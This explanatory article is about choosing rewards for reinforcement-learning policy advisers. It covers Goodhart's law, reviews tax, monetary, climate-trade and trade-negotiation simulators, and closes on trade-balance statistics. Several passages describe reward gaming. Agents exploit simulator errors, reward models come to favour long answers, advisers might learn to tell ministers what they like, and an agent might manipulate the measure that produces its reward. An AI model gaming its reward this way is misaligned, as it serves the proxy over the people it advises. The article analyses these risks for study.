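# Choosing a reward for reinforcement-learning policy advisers: social and political proxies, Goodhart's law and ways to check the reward

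## Rewards, advisers and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. A rule called the reward function returns a number after each step, and training changes the agent only to increase the sum of those numbers. An agent that plays chess can be rewarded according to the result of the game, but an agent that advises a government on tariffs, taxes, alliances or epidemics has no such result. Its designers instead reward quantities they can measure, such as the trade balance or the number of years an alliance has held. These quantities are proxies for the true objective, which is what the people the adviser serves want, whether or not anyone can write it down.

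### How an agent learns from reward

An agent might propose tariff rates to a trade ministry once a quarter. The state is the situation it faces, including current tariffs, the exchange rate, imports, exports and perhaps unemployment, though the agent often observes only part of this. The action is the set of tariffs it proposes. The economy then moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number, for instance the change in the trade balance. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, which is a different sense of the word from government policy. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run from start to finish.

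Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, contrast reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system predicts a label. A supervised system might predict how long someone will watch a video, while a reinforcement-learning agent chooses videos to maximise watch time. The difference matters when the measure is flawed. A small error in a forecast of the trade balance stays small, but an agent that maximises the trade balance will search out the actions that raise it most, including those that raise it without serving the goal it stands for.

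Rewards that come later usually count for less. The agent maximises the discounted return

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per quarter, a benefit ten years away counts for about 13% of the same benefit today. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts for about 67%. A trade agreement that hurts at first and pays off after a decade could look bad to one agent and good to the other, so whoever sets $\gamma$ has decided how much the next decade matters. Gilbert and colleagues give a homelier case: a self-driving car that plans over too short a horizon may slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, and one that plans over too long a horizon may crawl along to save fuel. Economists have long compared government policies with a sum of the same form. Robert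 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote it out as a "social objective function", a discounted total of how well the economy does in each period.

Learning by trial and error takes far more trials than any ministry could run. Designers therefore often train the agent in a simulator, a model of the economy, epidemic or group of states that computes the results of each action.

### Why a game supplies its own reward

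AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, received a reward of plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes how its forerunner, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and played only against itself. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. When a game ends, every observer can agree on the result, and the program can start again from the same position as often as the computing budget allows. Self-play also supplies an opponent of equal strength, so even a small improvement shows up in the results.

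A program can have a clear objective even when some information is hidden. The poker program Libratus could not see its opponents' cards, but its objective was still just to win money, and in January 2017 it finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days. The roboticist Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine that these successes shared a setting "where you can perfectly simulate the world".

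Advice on a trade agreement has none of these advantages. The agreement's effects spread over years and mix with those of recessions and currency movements, so nobody can directly measure what the advice contributed. The government signs or refuses once and cannot go back to try the other choice. Much also depends on how other states react. A trading partner may cooperate, stall, retaliate or elect a new government halfway through, whereas a chess opponent follows fixed rules and has interests exactly opposed to the player's.

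People also disagree about how good an outcome is, even after they have seen it. A tariff cut that lowers shop prices can close a factory, and shoppers and factory workers will score it differently. Gilbert and colleagues observe that someone has to reconcile the competing interests in social settings, "and not only on technical bases". A perfect simulator would remove the delay and allow any number of replays, but people would still have to decide how to weigh the shoppers against the workers.

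### Where an adviser's reward comes from

Designers can train an adviser in a simulator, from historical records or from human ratings of its advice, and the reward means something different in each case.

In a simulator, the designer defines the reward as a formula over simulated quantities, perhaps adding points for each percentage point of employment and subtracting points for inflation. The agent can work through millions of simulated quarters and try tariffs that no government would risk. The reward measures the simulated economy exactly, but not necessarily the real one. If the simulator models the economy wrongly, an agent that searches hard enough may find the error and earn points by exploiting it.

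In what Gilbert and colleagues call offline learning, an agent learns from historical records without trying anything out. The algorithm reweights past data to estimate what a new policy would have achieved. One advantage over a simulator is that the designer applies the reward formula to real outcomes, such as the change in the trade balance in the year after a government raised a tariff. But the record covers only what governments chose to do, and often omits why. If governments tended to raise tariffs in recessions, when imports fall anyway, the recession's effect will look like an effect of the tariff.

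With human ratings, people read recommendations and mark the better ones. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their marks, and the predicted mark becomes the reward. Nobody has to write a formula, and raters can consider things that no statistic covers. But the reward measures how good the advice looks to a rater today, years before its results are known. The reward model can also learn to score the wrong feature. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be long. The reward model may then come to score length, and the agent would write longer answers that are no better.

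### What a human decision-maker changes

An adviser is an agent that recommends an action, such as setting a tariff, to a person who may accept or reject the advice, whereas an agent that acts would set the tariff itself. The mathematical difference is small, because the minister who reads the advice becomes part of the environment the agent learns about.

The minister can refuse a plainly bad proposal and bring in facts that the state description leaves out, such as her private promise to a partner government. She also remains answerable for the decision. But she can refuse a proposal only if she sees what is wrong with it, and the flaws in bad trade advice may take years to show. The reward has also already shaped the list of options she chooses from. If the reward depends on whether she accepts a proposal, the agent may learn to propose what ministers like to hear.

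Video recommendation gives some idea of how much influence suggestions can have. Gilbert and colleagues, citing a 2018 news report, say that over 70% of YouTube views came from recommended videos, although viewers were free to click on something else. The figure does not apply directly to a ministry, because a minister with a staff chooses more carefully than a viewer picking the next clip. But it does suggest that the right to refuse suggestions does little to limit their influence when people seldom use it.

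### Means and ends

A terminal goal is something a person wants for itself, while an instrumental goal is wanted because it leads to something else. Governments mostly want a better trade balance (exports minus imports) as a means to jobs or to less dependence on foreign lenders, and they want stable alliances for security. Few people would welcome a trade surplus that arose because a recession had stopped households buying imports, or an alliance that lasted only because its strongest member punished any member that tried to leave.

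An agent whose reward function contains only the trade balance will keep improving it even after this stops creating jobs, because jobs do not enter its reward. A person who pursues the trade balance as a means of creating jobs can notice that it no longer does so and stop pursuing it.

### The origins of Goodhart's law

Central bankers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. They wanted low inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the money supply. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, explains that each country tended to target whichever measure of money had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could account for part of the breakdown, but it seemed worst for the measures that central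 banks had targeted.

Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, among those from its July 1975 meeting.

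The theory came from Lucas, who objected to the way economists estimated equations from past data and used them to simulate untried government policies. The numbers in those equations summarise people's decisions, he argued, and people decide differently when government policy changes. His example was an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. Households that expect their income to recover barely cut their spending, so they spend a larger share of their remaining income, and an equation fitted to earlier years gets the result wrong at once. Lucas accepted that the same equations could forecast the next few quarters well, but claimed that success at forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare government policies. His objection also applies to anyone who trains an adviser in a simulator and justifies the simulator by its forecasts.

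Goodhart's remark also applies to the authorities that set a target. They want to show that they met it, and may adjust their own behaviour or ignore others' manipulation of the figure. Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a law about this sort of corruption: the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote Campbell's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and think it arguably has the better claim to priority. The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

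### Four ways for a proxy to fail

These sayings cover four different mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. They write $G$ for the true goal and $M$ for the metric, or proxy. A decision-maker who cannot observe $G$ keeps only the options for which $M$ exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold is a simple form of optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how capably an agent searches for ways to raise its reward.

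**Regressional** Goodhart can occur when the proxy equals the goal plus random error, $M = G + \text{noise}$. Options with a very high $M$ tend to have both a high $G$ and a lucky error, so their $G$ is usually lower than their $M$. If the goal and the error follow bell curves of equal width, options that score ten points above average on $M$ are, on average, only five points above average on $G$. A ministry that picks the most promising of fifty possible trade deals will therefore usually pick one whose benefits its analysts overestimated. This effect may explain some of what Goodhart saw, since central banks chose the measures with the best past records, and such records are partly luck.

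Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest to overcome, because a statistician can mark high scores down in advance. Both can be right, because marking scores down corrects the expectation without making the proxy more accurate. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the shape of the error distribution determines whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful. Harm is more likely when the distribution has long tails, meaning that huge errors are more frequent.

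In the **extremal** kind, the proxy tracks the goal over the range that people have observed, but optimisation pushes beyond that range. The fitted relationship may be a simplification that holds only in ordinary cases, or the world may work differently past some boundary. For example, an adviser might learn from modest export subsidies that subsidies create jobs, and recommend one ten times larger. Firms would then run out of workers to hire, and only prices would rise. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply and typical options don't show that the change is coming.

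In **causal** Goodhart effects, the decision-maker's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen without any uncertainty about the original relationship or misunderstanding of it. For example, choosing windmill sites based on a wind model can slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. The action may affect a common cause of proxy and goal, a step between them, or the proxy alone. If strong export industries have raised both employment and the trade balance, an adviser might propose import quotas that improve the trade balance but leave employment unchanged. The long answers that a reward model scores highly are another example.

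In the **adversarial** form, other parties exploit the proxy for their own goals. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant qualify with "supposedly", British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect the money. An ally that learns that an adviser counts joint declarations as a sign of stability could sign many of them, collect the aid that follows and spend nothing on defence. The agent itself can also exploit the proxy by manipulating the measure that produces its reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not capture this in its experiments, because the models of 2022 were too weak to attempt it, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

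*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this grouping on the grounds that the adversarial class is too broad to be of much use and that the original law was not about the regressional effect. The second objection seems historically fair, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapsed under pressure, while in the regressional case the relationship stays the same and the chosen option falls short of its score. The regressional case is still worth including for an adviser. Regressional and extremal errors need only a search through options, so they are already in the recommendation when the minister reads it. Causal failure begins when a government acts on the advice, and adversarial failure can begin as soon as other states find out what the adviser rewards.

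## How published systems turn social goals into a reward

Researchers have built agents that act as tax authorities, central banks, regions negotiating over climate and countries negotiating over trade. For each one, they had to write the goal as a formula that returns a number. The formulas are short, and details that look technical, such as the range over which an indicator is rescaled, often settle political questions.

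### Equality times productivity

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated government, the planner, to set income taxes in a small artificial economy. Four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. Each worker is also a reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward rises with its coins and falls with its effort. Each extra coin adds less reward than the last. Ten times in each run, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulator divides the revenue equally among the workers.

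The planner and the workers learn together. This partly answers Lucas's objection, because the simulated workers change how they work when taxes change, but they may not respond as real workers would.

Redistribution makes incomes more equal but can discourage work. Zheng and colleagues wanted a reward that would balance the two effects, so they multiplied equality by productivity:

$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2N\sum_i x_i}, \qquad \text{productivity} = \sum_i x_i$$

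Here $x_i$ is the number of coins that worker $i$ holds after taxes and transfers, and $N$ is the number of workers. The long fraction is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality based on the gaps between every pair of people. Equality is 1 when everyone holds the same amount and 0 when one worker holds everything. The planner's reward at each step is the change in the product, so without discounting the rewards add up to the product at the end of the run.

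Suppose the four workers hold 100, 100, 100 and 700 coins. Productivity is 1,000, equality is 0.4 and the product is 400. If the richest worker earns another 200 coins and keeps them, productivity rises to 1,200, equality falls to one third, and the product is still 400. This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Multiplying out the definitions for four workers, ordered from poorest to richest, gives

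$$\text{equality} \times \text{productivity} = 2x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + 0\cdot x_4$$

An extra coin for the poorest worker adds 2 to the product, while one for the richest adds nothing unless taxes or trade pass some of it on to others. The formula therefore gives more weight to some workers' income than to others', even though it looks like a neutral balance between two goals, and many people would dispute that weighting.

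The product also leaves out effort. The planner gets the same reward from two tax schedules that lead to the same coins, even if people work twice as long under one of them. Zheng and colleagues list alternatives that would count effort by adding up workers' utilities instead of their coins. One gives every worker equal weight, another counts only the poorest, and a third weights each worker by the inverse of their coins, so a worker with 100 coins counts four times as much as one with 400. The training method works with any of these.

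The planner's rivals were an economy without taxes, the US federal schedule of 2018, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the marginal tax rate at income $z$ to

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + \alpha(z)\,e(z)}$$

where $e(z)$ measures how strongly incomes respond to the tax rate, $\alpha(z)$ describes the shape of the income distribution, and $G(z)$ is the average weight the government gives to people earning more than $z$. The rate comes out lower where people respond strongly, and higher where the government cares less about those further up.

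After 400 million training samples, the planner reached a product of 1,664, 16% above the 1,435 reached with Saez's formula. Compared with no taxes, the planner's schedule raised equality from 39% to 57% and lowered output by 11%. Part of the gain came from how the workers divided their tasks. The most skilled worker gathered fewer of its own materials under the planner's schedule than under Saez's and bought more from the others, which spread income before any tax was due.

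The 16% figure somewhat overstates the planner's advantage, because the planner trained on the same product that was used to compare the two. Saez's formula instead maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Zheng and colleagues used the formula as a baseline because they found that it also tended to raise the product.

The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax without being programmed to. Where the marginal rate falls as income rises, a worker can pay less tax by concentrating its income in fewer periods. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 20% above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 coins in tax, while one who earns 200 in one period and nothing in the next pays 60. Workers alternated between high and low incomes in this way under both Saez's schedule and the planner's. The planner still did better than Saez's schedule, presumably because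 it had trained against workers who were already doing this. The workers were exploiting the tax rule and not the planner's reward, which depended on the coins they actually held and so was harder to manipulate than a reward based on reported income.

Zheng and colleagues then tested a learned tax schedule on online workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid according to how well they did. In 51 runs with 58 participants, the schedule beat the no-tax economy on equality times productivity and did about as well as Saez's formula. In a second batch of 60 runs, it beat all three rivals on welfare weighted by inverse income, which is encouraging because the planner had not trained on this measure. But the researchers had switched off trading, picked the schedule from several that did well in simulation, and cut the income brackets to a third to suit slower human players.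 They also dropped 14 runs in which total output fell below 1,000 coins, reasoning that players had lost their connection or stopped taking part. Output is half of the score, so this filter could have affected the comparison. People also blocked each other's access to resources, which the simulated workers never learned to do.

The 2020 paper does not endorse its tax schedule for a real economy. A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), calls economic simulation with machine learning "a powerful policy and mechanism design framework". *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) builds on that version, but is a self-described proof of concept and does not endorse its learned policies for real policymaking. The peer-reviewed version, *The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), appeared in *Science Advances*.

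A later simulator, *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), models a larger economy with up to 10,000 households. It is calibrated to real data and adds savings, firms and taxes on wealth and consumption. The user chooses economic growth, equality, social welfare or a mixture as the government's goal. If the user chooses growth, the reward is the percentage change in output in each period and does not depend on how income is distributed. The simulated households also learned to avoid tax.

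### Penalties for missing a target

Central banks have official goals for inflation and employment, which makes their reward look easier to write. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, trained agents to raise, hold or cut a simulated US interest rate every quarter for up to 20 years. The reward was

$$r_t = -\left[\,1.0\,(\pi_t - 2)^2 + 0.5\,(u_t - 4.5)^2 + 0.1\,(\Delta i_t)^2\,\right]$$

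where $\pi_t$ is inflation, $u_t$ unemployment and $\Delta i_t$ the change in the interest rate, all in per cent or percentage points. The first two terms express the Federal Reserve's mandate to control inflation and unemployment, and the last discourages abrupt moves.

Squaring makes large misses count far more than small ones, so one quarter with inflation four points off target adds the same penalty as sixteen quarters with inflation one point off. It also makes the penalty symmetric, so unemployment of 3% adds the same penalty as unemployment of 6%, although few voters would see the two as equally bad. The formula already penalises inflation separately, so if it also penalises very low unemployment because that tends to bring inflation later, as an economist might suggest, it penalises the agent twice for the same problem.

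The term for abrupt moves is one of three in the reward, but in practice it gave the agent little incentive to keep interest rates stable. Most of the agents could change the rate by at most half a point, which adds 0.025 to the loss, while missing the inflation target by one point adds 1. The term made up about 0.1% of the best agent's total loss.

The best agent used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Its average loss per quarter was 11.27, about 9% lower than the 12.43 for the Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the gap between actual and potential output. Never changing the rate gave a loss of 12.94. However, results varied so much from run to run that Wang and colleagues call the agent's lead over the next-best method negligible.

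The 9% advantage depends on the weights in the formula as well as on the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues report the loss separately for each term, so the advantage can be recalculated with different weights. The agent controlled inflation better than the Taylor rule did, and unemployment very slightly worse. The same behaviour would give an advantage of about 7% if a point of unemployment counted as much as a point of inflation, and about 5% if it counted twice as much. An agent trained on the new weights would behave differently and might do better, but the weights would still be an assumption that training cannot check. Wang and colleagues describe their weights as somewhat arbitrary.

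They also trained and tested the agents in the same model, a set of linear equations fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025. They accept that the results therefore show how well each method optimises under known rules, but give little evidence of how well it would work if the economy changed in response to the central bank. Lucas's objection applies here too, and this design, unlike that of the tax simulation, does nothing to address it. The formula also has no term for who loses a job when unemployment rises, for house prices, or for the stability of banks.

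### Trade as a means to consumption

A trade adviser's designers can avoid rewarding trade itself. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, introduced RICE-N, a simulator in which fictitious regions of the world negotiate over climate and trade. In each step, typically five years long, a region decides how much to save, how much to spend on cutting emissions, what to import and what tariffs to charge. Its reward is the utility of what its people consume:

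$$r_{i,t} = \frac{L_{i,t}}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{C_{i,t}}{L_{i,t}}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $L_{i,t}$ is the region's population, $C_{i,t}$ its total consumption, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Consumption combines home-made and foreign goods:

$$C_{i,t} = \Big(\psi^{\text{dom}} C_{i,i,t}^{\lambda} + \sum_{j \neq i} \psi^{\text{for}} \big[x_{i,j,t}(1-\tau_{i,j,t})\big]^{\lambda}\Big)^{1/\lambda}$$

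Here $C_{i,i,t}$ is consumption of the region's own goods, $x_{i,j,t}$ is what it imports from region $j$, and $\tau_{i,j,t}$ is the tariff it charges on those imports. The constants $\psi$ weight home and foreign goods, and $\lambda$ governs how easily one can replace the other. Zhang and colleagues took this form from standard trade models, in which people like variety and so want goods from several places.

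Trade affects this reward only through the goods that people end up with. Exports reduce what is left to consume at home, so a region exports in order to import. An agent rewarded for its trade surplus would instead sell as much as possible and buy as little as possible. The simulator records each region's balance of trade, but the reward doesn't include it.

The formula treats tariffs in the same way. A region that charges a 20% tariff on 100 units of imports has only 80 units left to consume, so in that step the tariff hurts the region that imposes it. The tariff can benefit that region only by changing what other regions do. Zhang and colleagues suggest using tariffs this way, for instance by having a region charge higher tariffs on partners that cut emissions less than it does, or by forming a climate club whose members all charge a minimum tariff on outsiders. Only an audit of trained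 regions' behaviour could show whether they learn to treat trade as a means to an end.

This reward also counts climate change only to the extent that warming damages the economy and so lowers consumption. A lost species or a flooded coastline does not affect the reward unless it reduces consumption. Because the formula uses a region's average consumption per person, it gives the same reward whether everyone in the region consumes the average or a few people consume nearly everything.

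Each region maximises its own reward, so without negotiation the simulation reproduces the familiar problem that everyone gains from a cooler climate but nobody wants to pay for it. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which each region proposes a pair of emission-cutting rates to every other region, one for itself and one for the partner, and accepted proposals become minimum rates. Over 100 repetitions, global temperature rose less with negotiation than without it. The simulator enforced the agreements by removing any action that would break them, which Zhang and colleagues admit is less realistic than letting regions cheat and face punishment. The result shows that binding agreements help, but not whether self-interested regions would keep agreements they were free to break.

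To judge the world as a whole, Zhang and colleagues plot each outcome by temperature and total economic output, then look for outcomes that can't be improved on one axis without getting worse on the other. They score a set of negotiating rules by the area its best outcomes cover on this plot, so rules score well if they offer good results across the whole range of trade-offs. They argue that choosing among those outcomes is a social choice that should not be built into the framework. But choosing the two axes is also a political decision, because a negotiation that protected poor regions but slightly reduced total output would score worse for it.

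### An economic index with trade inside it

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), by contrast, puts trade directly into the reward. Six simulated countries bargain over tariffs and market shares once a year for five years, with results every quarter. A country's reward is the quarterly change in its Economic Health Index, a composite index (one score made from several rescaled and weighted indicators). Kong and colleagues wanted a common score in which goals compete. For instance, importing more may relieve a shortage of critical goods but worsen the trade balance.

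Each indicator is first converted to a score between 0 and 1. For growth of $g$%, the score is $(g+5)/15$, so growth of −5% scores 0 and growth of 10% scores 1. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. The index is the weighted sum of six such scores, and Kong and colleagues report it on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column of the table is calculated from the weights and ranges.

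| Indicator | Weight | Worst score at | Best score at | Index points for an improvement of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.20 | −5% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Unemployment | 0.15 | 25% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Inflation | 0.15 | 6 points from 2% | 2% | 2.5 |
| Trade balance | 0.20 | 10% of GDP, surplus or deficit | zero | 2.0 |
| Export targets | 0.15 | 100% off target | on target | 0.15 |
| Import targets | 0.15 | 100% off target | on target | 0.15 |

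Inflation and unemployment have the same weight, but a one-point change in inflation moves the index four times as far as a one-point change in unemployment, because unemployment has a much wider range. Closing a trade gap worth 1% of GDP earns as much reward as cutting unemployment by more than three points. This trade-off depends as much on the ranges as on the weights, so it might surprise a finance minister who approved the list of weights.

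The trade balance also affects the index through growth. In the simulator's growth equation, the trade balance has a fixed positive coefficient, so a surplus raises growth. The balance score, however, falls with either a surplus or a deficit. Closing a deficit therefore improves both growth and the balance score, while increasing a surplus raises growth but lowers the balance score. Kong and colleagues state that the coefficients are part of the benchmark's mechanics and not estimates from data. An agent that learns in this simulator that improving the trade balance helps growth has therefore learned an assumption the designers built in.

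The agents in this study are copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, with different instructions and memories. Their weights stay fixed, so the study does not train them with reinforcement learning. The adaptive agent, TACTIC, records the outcome of each deal, keeps notes on its partners, and uses both in later talks. Its planning instructions are to support growth, limit inflation and unemployment, maintain trade balance and secure critical supplies, but they don't specify how much each goal is worth. So although the formal description of the game defines the index as a reward, in practice the index mainly serves to measure results.

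Kong and colleagues used the index to test whether a negotiator can be judged by how often it reaches agreement. A model given only the current situation and an instruction to reason step by step reached agreement in 75% of talks, but ended with an index of 57.1. TACTIC reached agreement in 85% of talks and had an index of 68.8. Over 20 successive games, TACTIC's index rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version with no memory between games reached 65.2. Those averages come from only three random seeds, and Kong and colleagues warn that their samples are too small for strong claims about significance.

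The records of individual talks show why some agreements have little effect. In one case, two countries agreed in broad terms on access for machinery, and the exporter's shortfall against its target fell only from 24% to 21%. A narrower deal, with a specific market share and a specific tariff cut, brought it down to 10%. The simulator sometimes rejects vague terms because it cannot turn them into a tariff or a share. In other cases the terms are valid, but the exporter has promised more than it can produce, so the simulator rations its output among the buyers.

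Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor proxy for the value of the deals, but their own averages support this only in part. The agreement rate ranks the five agents they compared, including a random one and a rule-based one, in the same order as the index does. However, it is a poor measure of how much better one agent is than another. The step-by-step model scored 40 points higher than the rule-based agent on agreement and 10 points higher on the index, while TACTIC scored 10 points higher than the step-by-step model on agreement and almost 12 points higher on the index. None of the five was rewarded for agreeing, so Goodhart's law did not yet apply. An agent rewarded for agreeing could presumably reach a rate near 100% by signing vague deals like the one over machinery.

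Kong and colleagues say that the index does not measure welfare, that the results are not policy advice, and that other weights might change the ranking of the agents.

### Choices that every design makes

The designers of all four systems had to decide which indicators to count, how to scale and weight them, and what period and which people to cover.

The scaling of a reward matters most in a crisis. In *TradeWar* the inflation score reaches zero at 8%, so an agent earns nothing for halving inflation from 18% to 9%. Under the central-bank formula, the same reduction would remove most of the penalty. An agent trained on the *TradeWar* score might therefore ignore inflation and pursue whatever still earns points, while one trained on the central-bank formula would sacrifice nearly everything else to bring inflation down.

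None of these papers gives much detail on where its weights came from. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, offers an explanation based on how two disciplines work. Economists put most of their effort into specifying and estimating people's objectives and how the world responds, and the best decision then follows almost as a by-product. Reinforcement learning belongs to the tradition of control engineers, who usually take the objective as given and work on computing the best decision. Taking the objective as given works well for a robot arm, but citizens disagree about what the objective of a tax system should be.

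The period covered depends on the form of the reward as well as on the discount factor. When the reward is the change in an index and there is no discounting, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\text{EHI}_{t+1} - \text{EHI}_t) = \text{EHI}_T - \text{EHI}_0$$

where EHI is the Economic Health Index and $T$ the last quarter. Only the start and the end count. A country that went through four years of mass unemployment and recovered in the final quarter would earn the same total as one that never had any. The tax planner's reward has the same form but does less harm, because coins accumulate and the final holdings still reflect what workers earned early on. The central-bank formula charges for every bad quarter, and with the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used for Q-learning, a quarter 20 years away still counts for about 45% of the present one. In RICE-N,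 Zhang and colleagues gave every region the same discount factor for want of any agreed alternative, although they note that real governments often revise theirs when a new administration takes over.

Only the tax planner's reward distinguishes between individuals. The central-bank formula uses national averages. RICE-N and *TradeWar* reward each region or country for its own results, so an agent's reward doesn't directly fall when its gains harm a neighbour. That would be an odd reward for an adviser meant to be shared by several allies, though it may be a fair model of how governments behave.

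None of these systems rewards alliance stability. Regions in RICE-N can form climate clubs, and TACTIC keeps a trust score for each partner, but a lasting partnership adds to their reward only through any consumption or index points it brings. Only *TradeWar* treats the trade balance as a goal in itself.

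## Trade balance: what it measures and what happened when governments targeted it

A country's trade balance is its exports minus its imports, either with the whole world (the overall balance) or with a single partner (a bilateral balance). A dentist runs a deficit with her supermarket and a surplus with her patients, and she can't tell from either figure whether she is living beyond her means. Bilateral balances between countries are about as uninformative, but governments have often targeted them.

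### Several versions of one number

Many published figures cover goods only. The United States had a goods deficit of $218.8 billion with the European Union in 2025 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025*, 2026). With services included, it had a $2.0 billion surplus with the EU in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026*, 2026). The goods deficit had narrowed by then, but an agent rewarded for the balance with the EU could still face a deficit or a surplus depending on whether its designers counted services such as software and banking.

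Because of price changes, a deficit can also shrink in dollars while growing in real terms. In September 2026 the US goods deficit shrank by 0.5% in dollars but grew by 3% after adjustment for inflation, according to WAM's *US trade deficit narrows to US$105 billion in September* (2026). First estimates are also revised. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, August 2026* (2026) raised the July 2026 deficit in goods and services to $92.8 billion, from the $88.6 billion estimated a month earlier. An agent rewarded on the first estimate would have received credit for about $4 billion of improvement that the revision removed.

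### Saving, investment and the balance

National income can be written as

$$Y = C + I + G + X - M + N$$

where $C$ is household consumption, $I$ investment, $G$ government purchases, $X$ exports, $M$ imports, and $N$ the net income and transfers that the country receives from abroad, such as dividends and interest. The current account is the trade balance plus this last item, $X - M + N$. National saving is the income that neither households nor the government consume, $S = Y - C - G$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

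$$S - I = X - M + N$$

By an accounting identity, a country that invests more than it saves must run a current-account deficit, with foreigners financing the difference. A tariff can therefore shrink the deficit only if the country saves more or invests less. It could raise government saving by bringing in revenue, or lower investment by making machines more expensive. The consultancy Whiteshield uses the identity to argue that tariffs barely affect the overall deficit, but the identity alone doesn't prove this.

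Neither a trade surplus nor a trade deficit is good or bad in itself. A country may run a deficit because it is borrowing to build factories whose earnings will repay the loan, or because it is borrowing to pay for holidays. A surplus may come from households saving for old age, or from firms that see nothing at home worth investing in.

Suppose a country exports 300 and imports 350, so its deficit is 50. A recession then cuts household and business spending, and imports fall by 10% to 315. If exports stay at 300, the deficit falls to 15. People are poorer and some have lost their jobs, but an agent rewarded for the trade balance would get a higher reward. Even a composite index may not prevent this. If the country's GDP was 1,000 and growth dropped from 2% to −3%, the *TradeWar* index would add slightly more points for the smaller deficit than it subtracted for the lost growth, so only its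 other indicators could reflect the recession.

The US trade deficit also fell by more than 40% between 2008 and 2009, while unemployment climbed towards 10%. In October 2026, the goods deficit rose to $149.5 billion, the largest since March 2025, according to *US goods trade deficit deteriorates further as AI helps to lift imports* (2026). The economy had just grown at an annual rate of 4.3%, and firms were importing computers for data centres at a record pace. An agent rewarded for improving the trade balance would have been rewarded during the recession and penalised during the boom.

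### Reasons to watch it anyway

A country pays for a trade deficit by borrowing abroad or selling assets to foreigners, and it then owes them interest or dividends. For decades the United States earned more on its investments abroad than it paid to foreign investors, but in 2024 it earned less than it paid. The Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the tariffs, lists this change among the administration's reasons for imposing them. A deficit is a more immediate danger for a poorer country with debts in a foreign currency, because lenders can stop lending before the country has time to adjust.

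Deficits can also accompany dependence on a rival and the loss of industries that are hard to rebuild. Once a factory closes, its suppliers find other customers and its workers find other jobs, and a later fall in the exchange rate may not bring them back. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) made both arguments in November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), it found that other countries' excess factory capacity had reduced American manufacturing production, jobs and investment, and had made the United States reliant on inputs from non-market economies.

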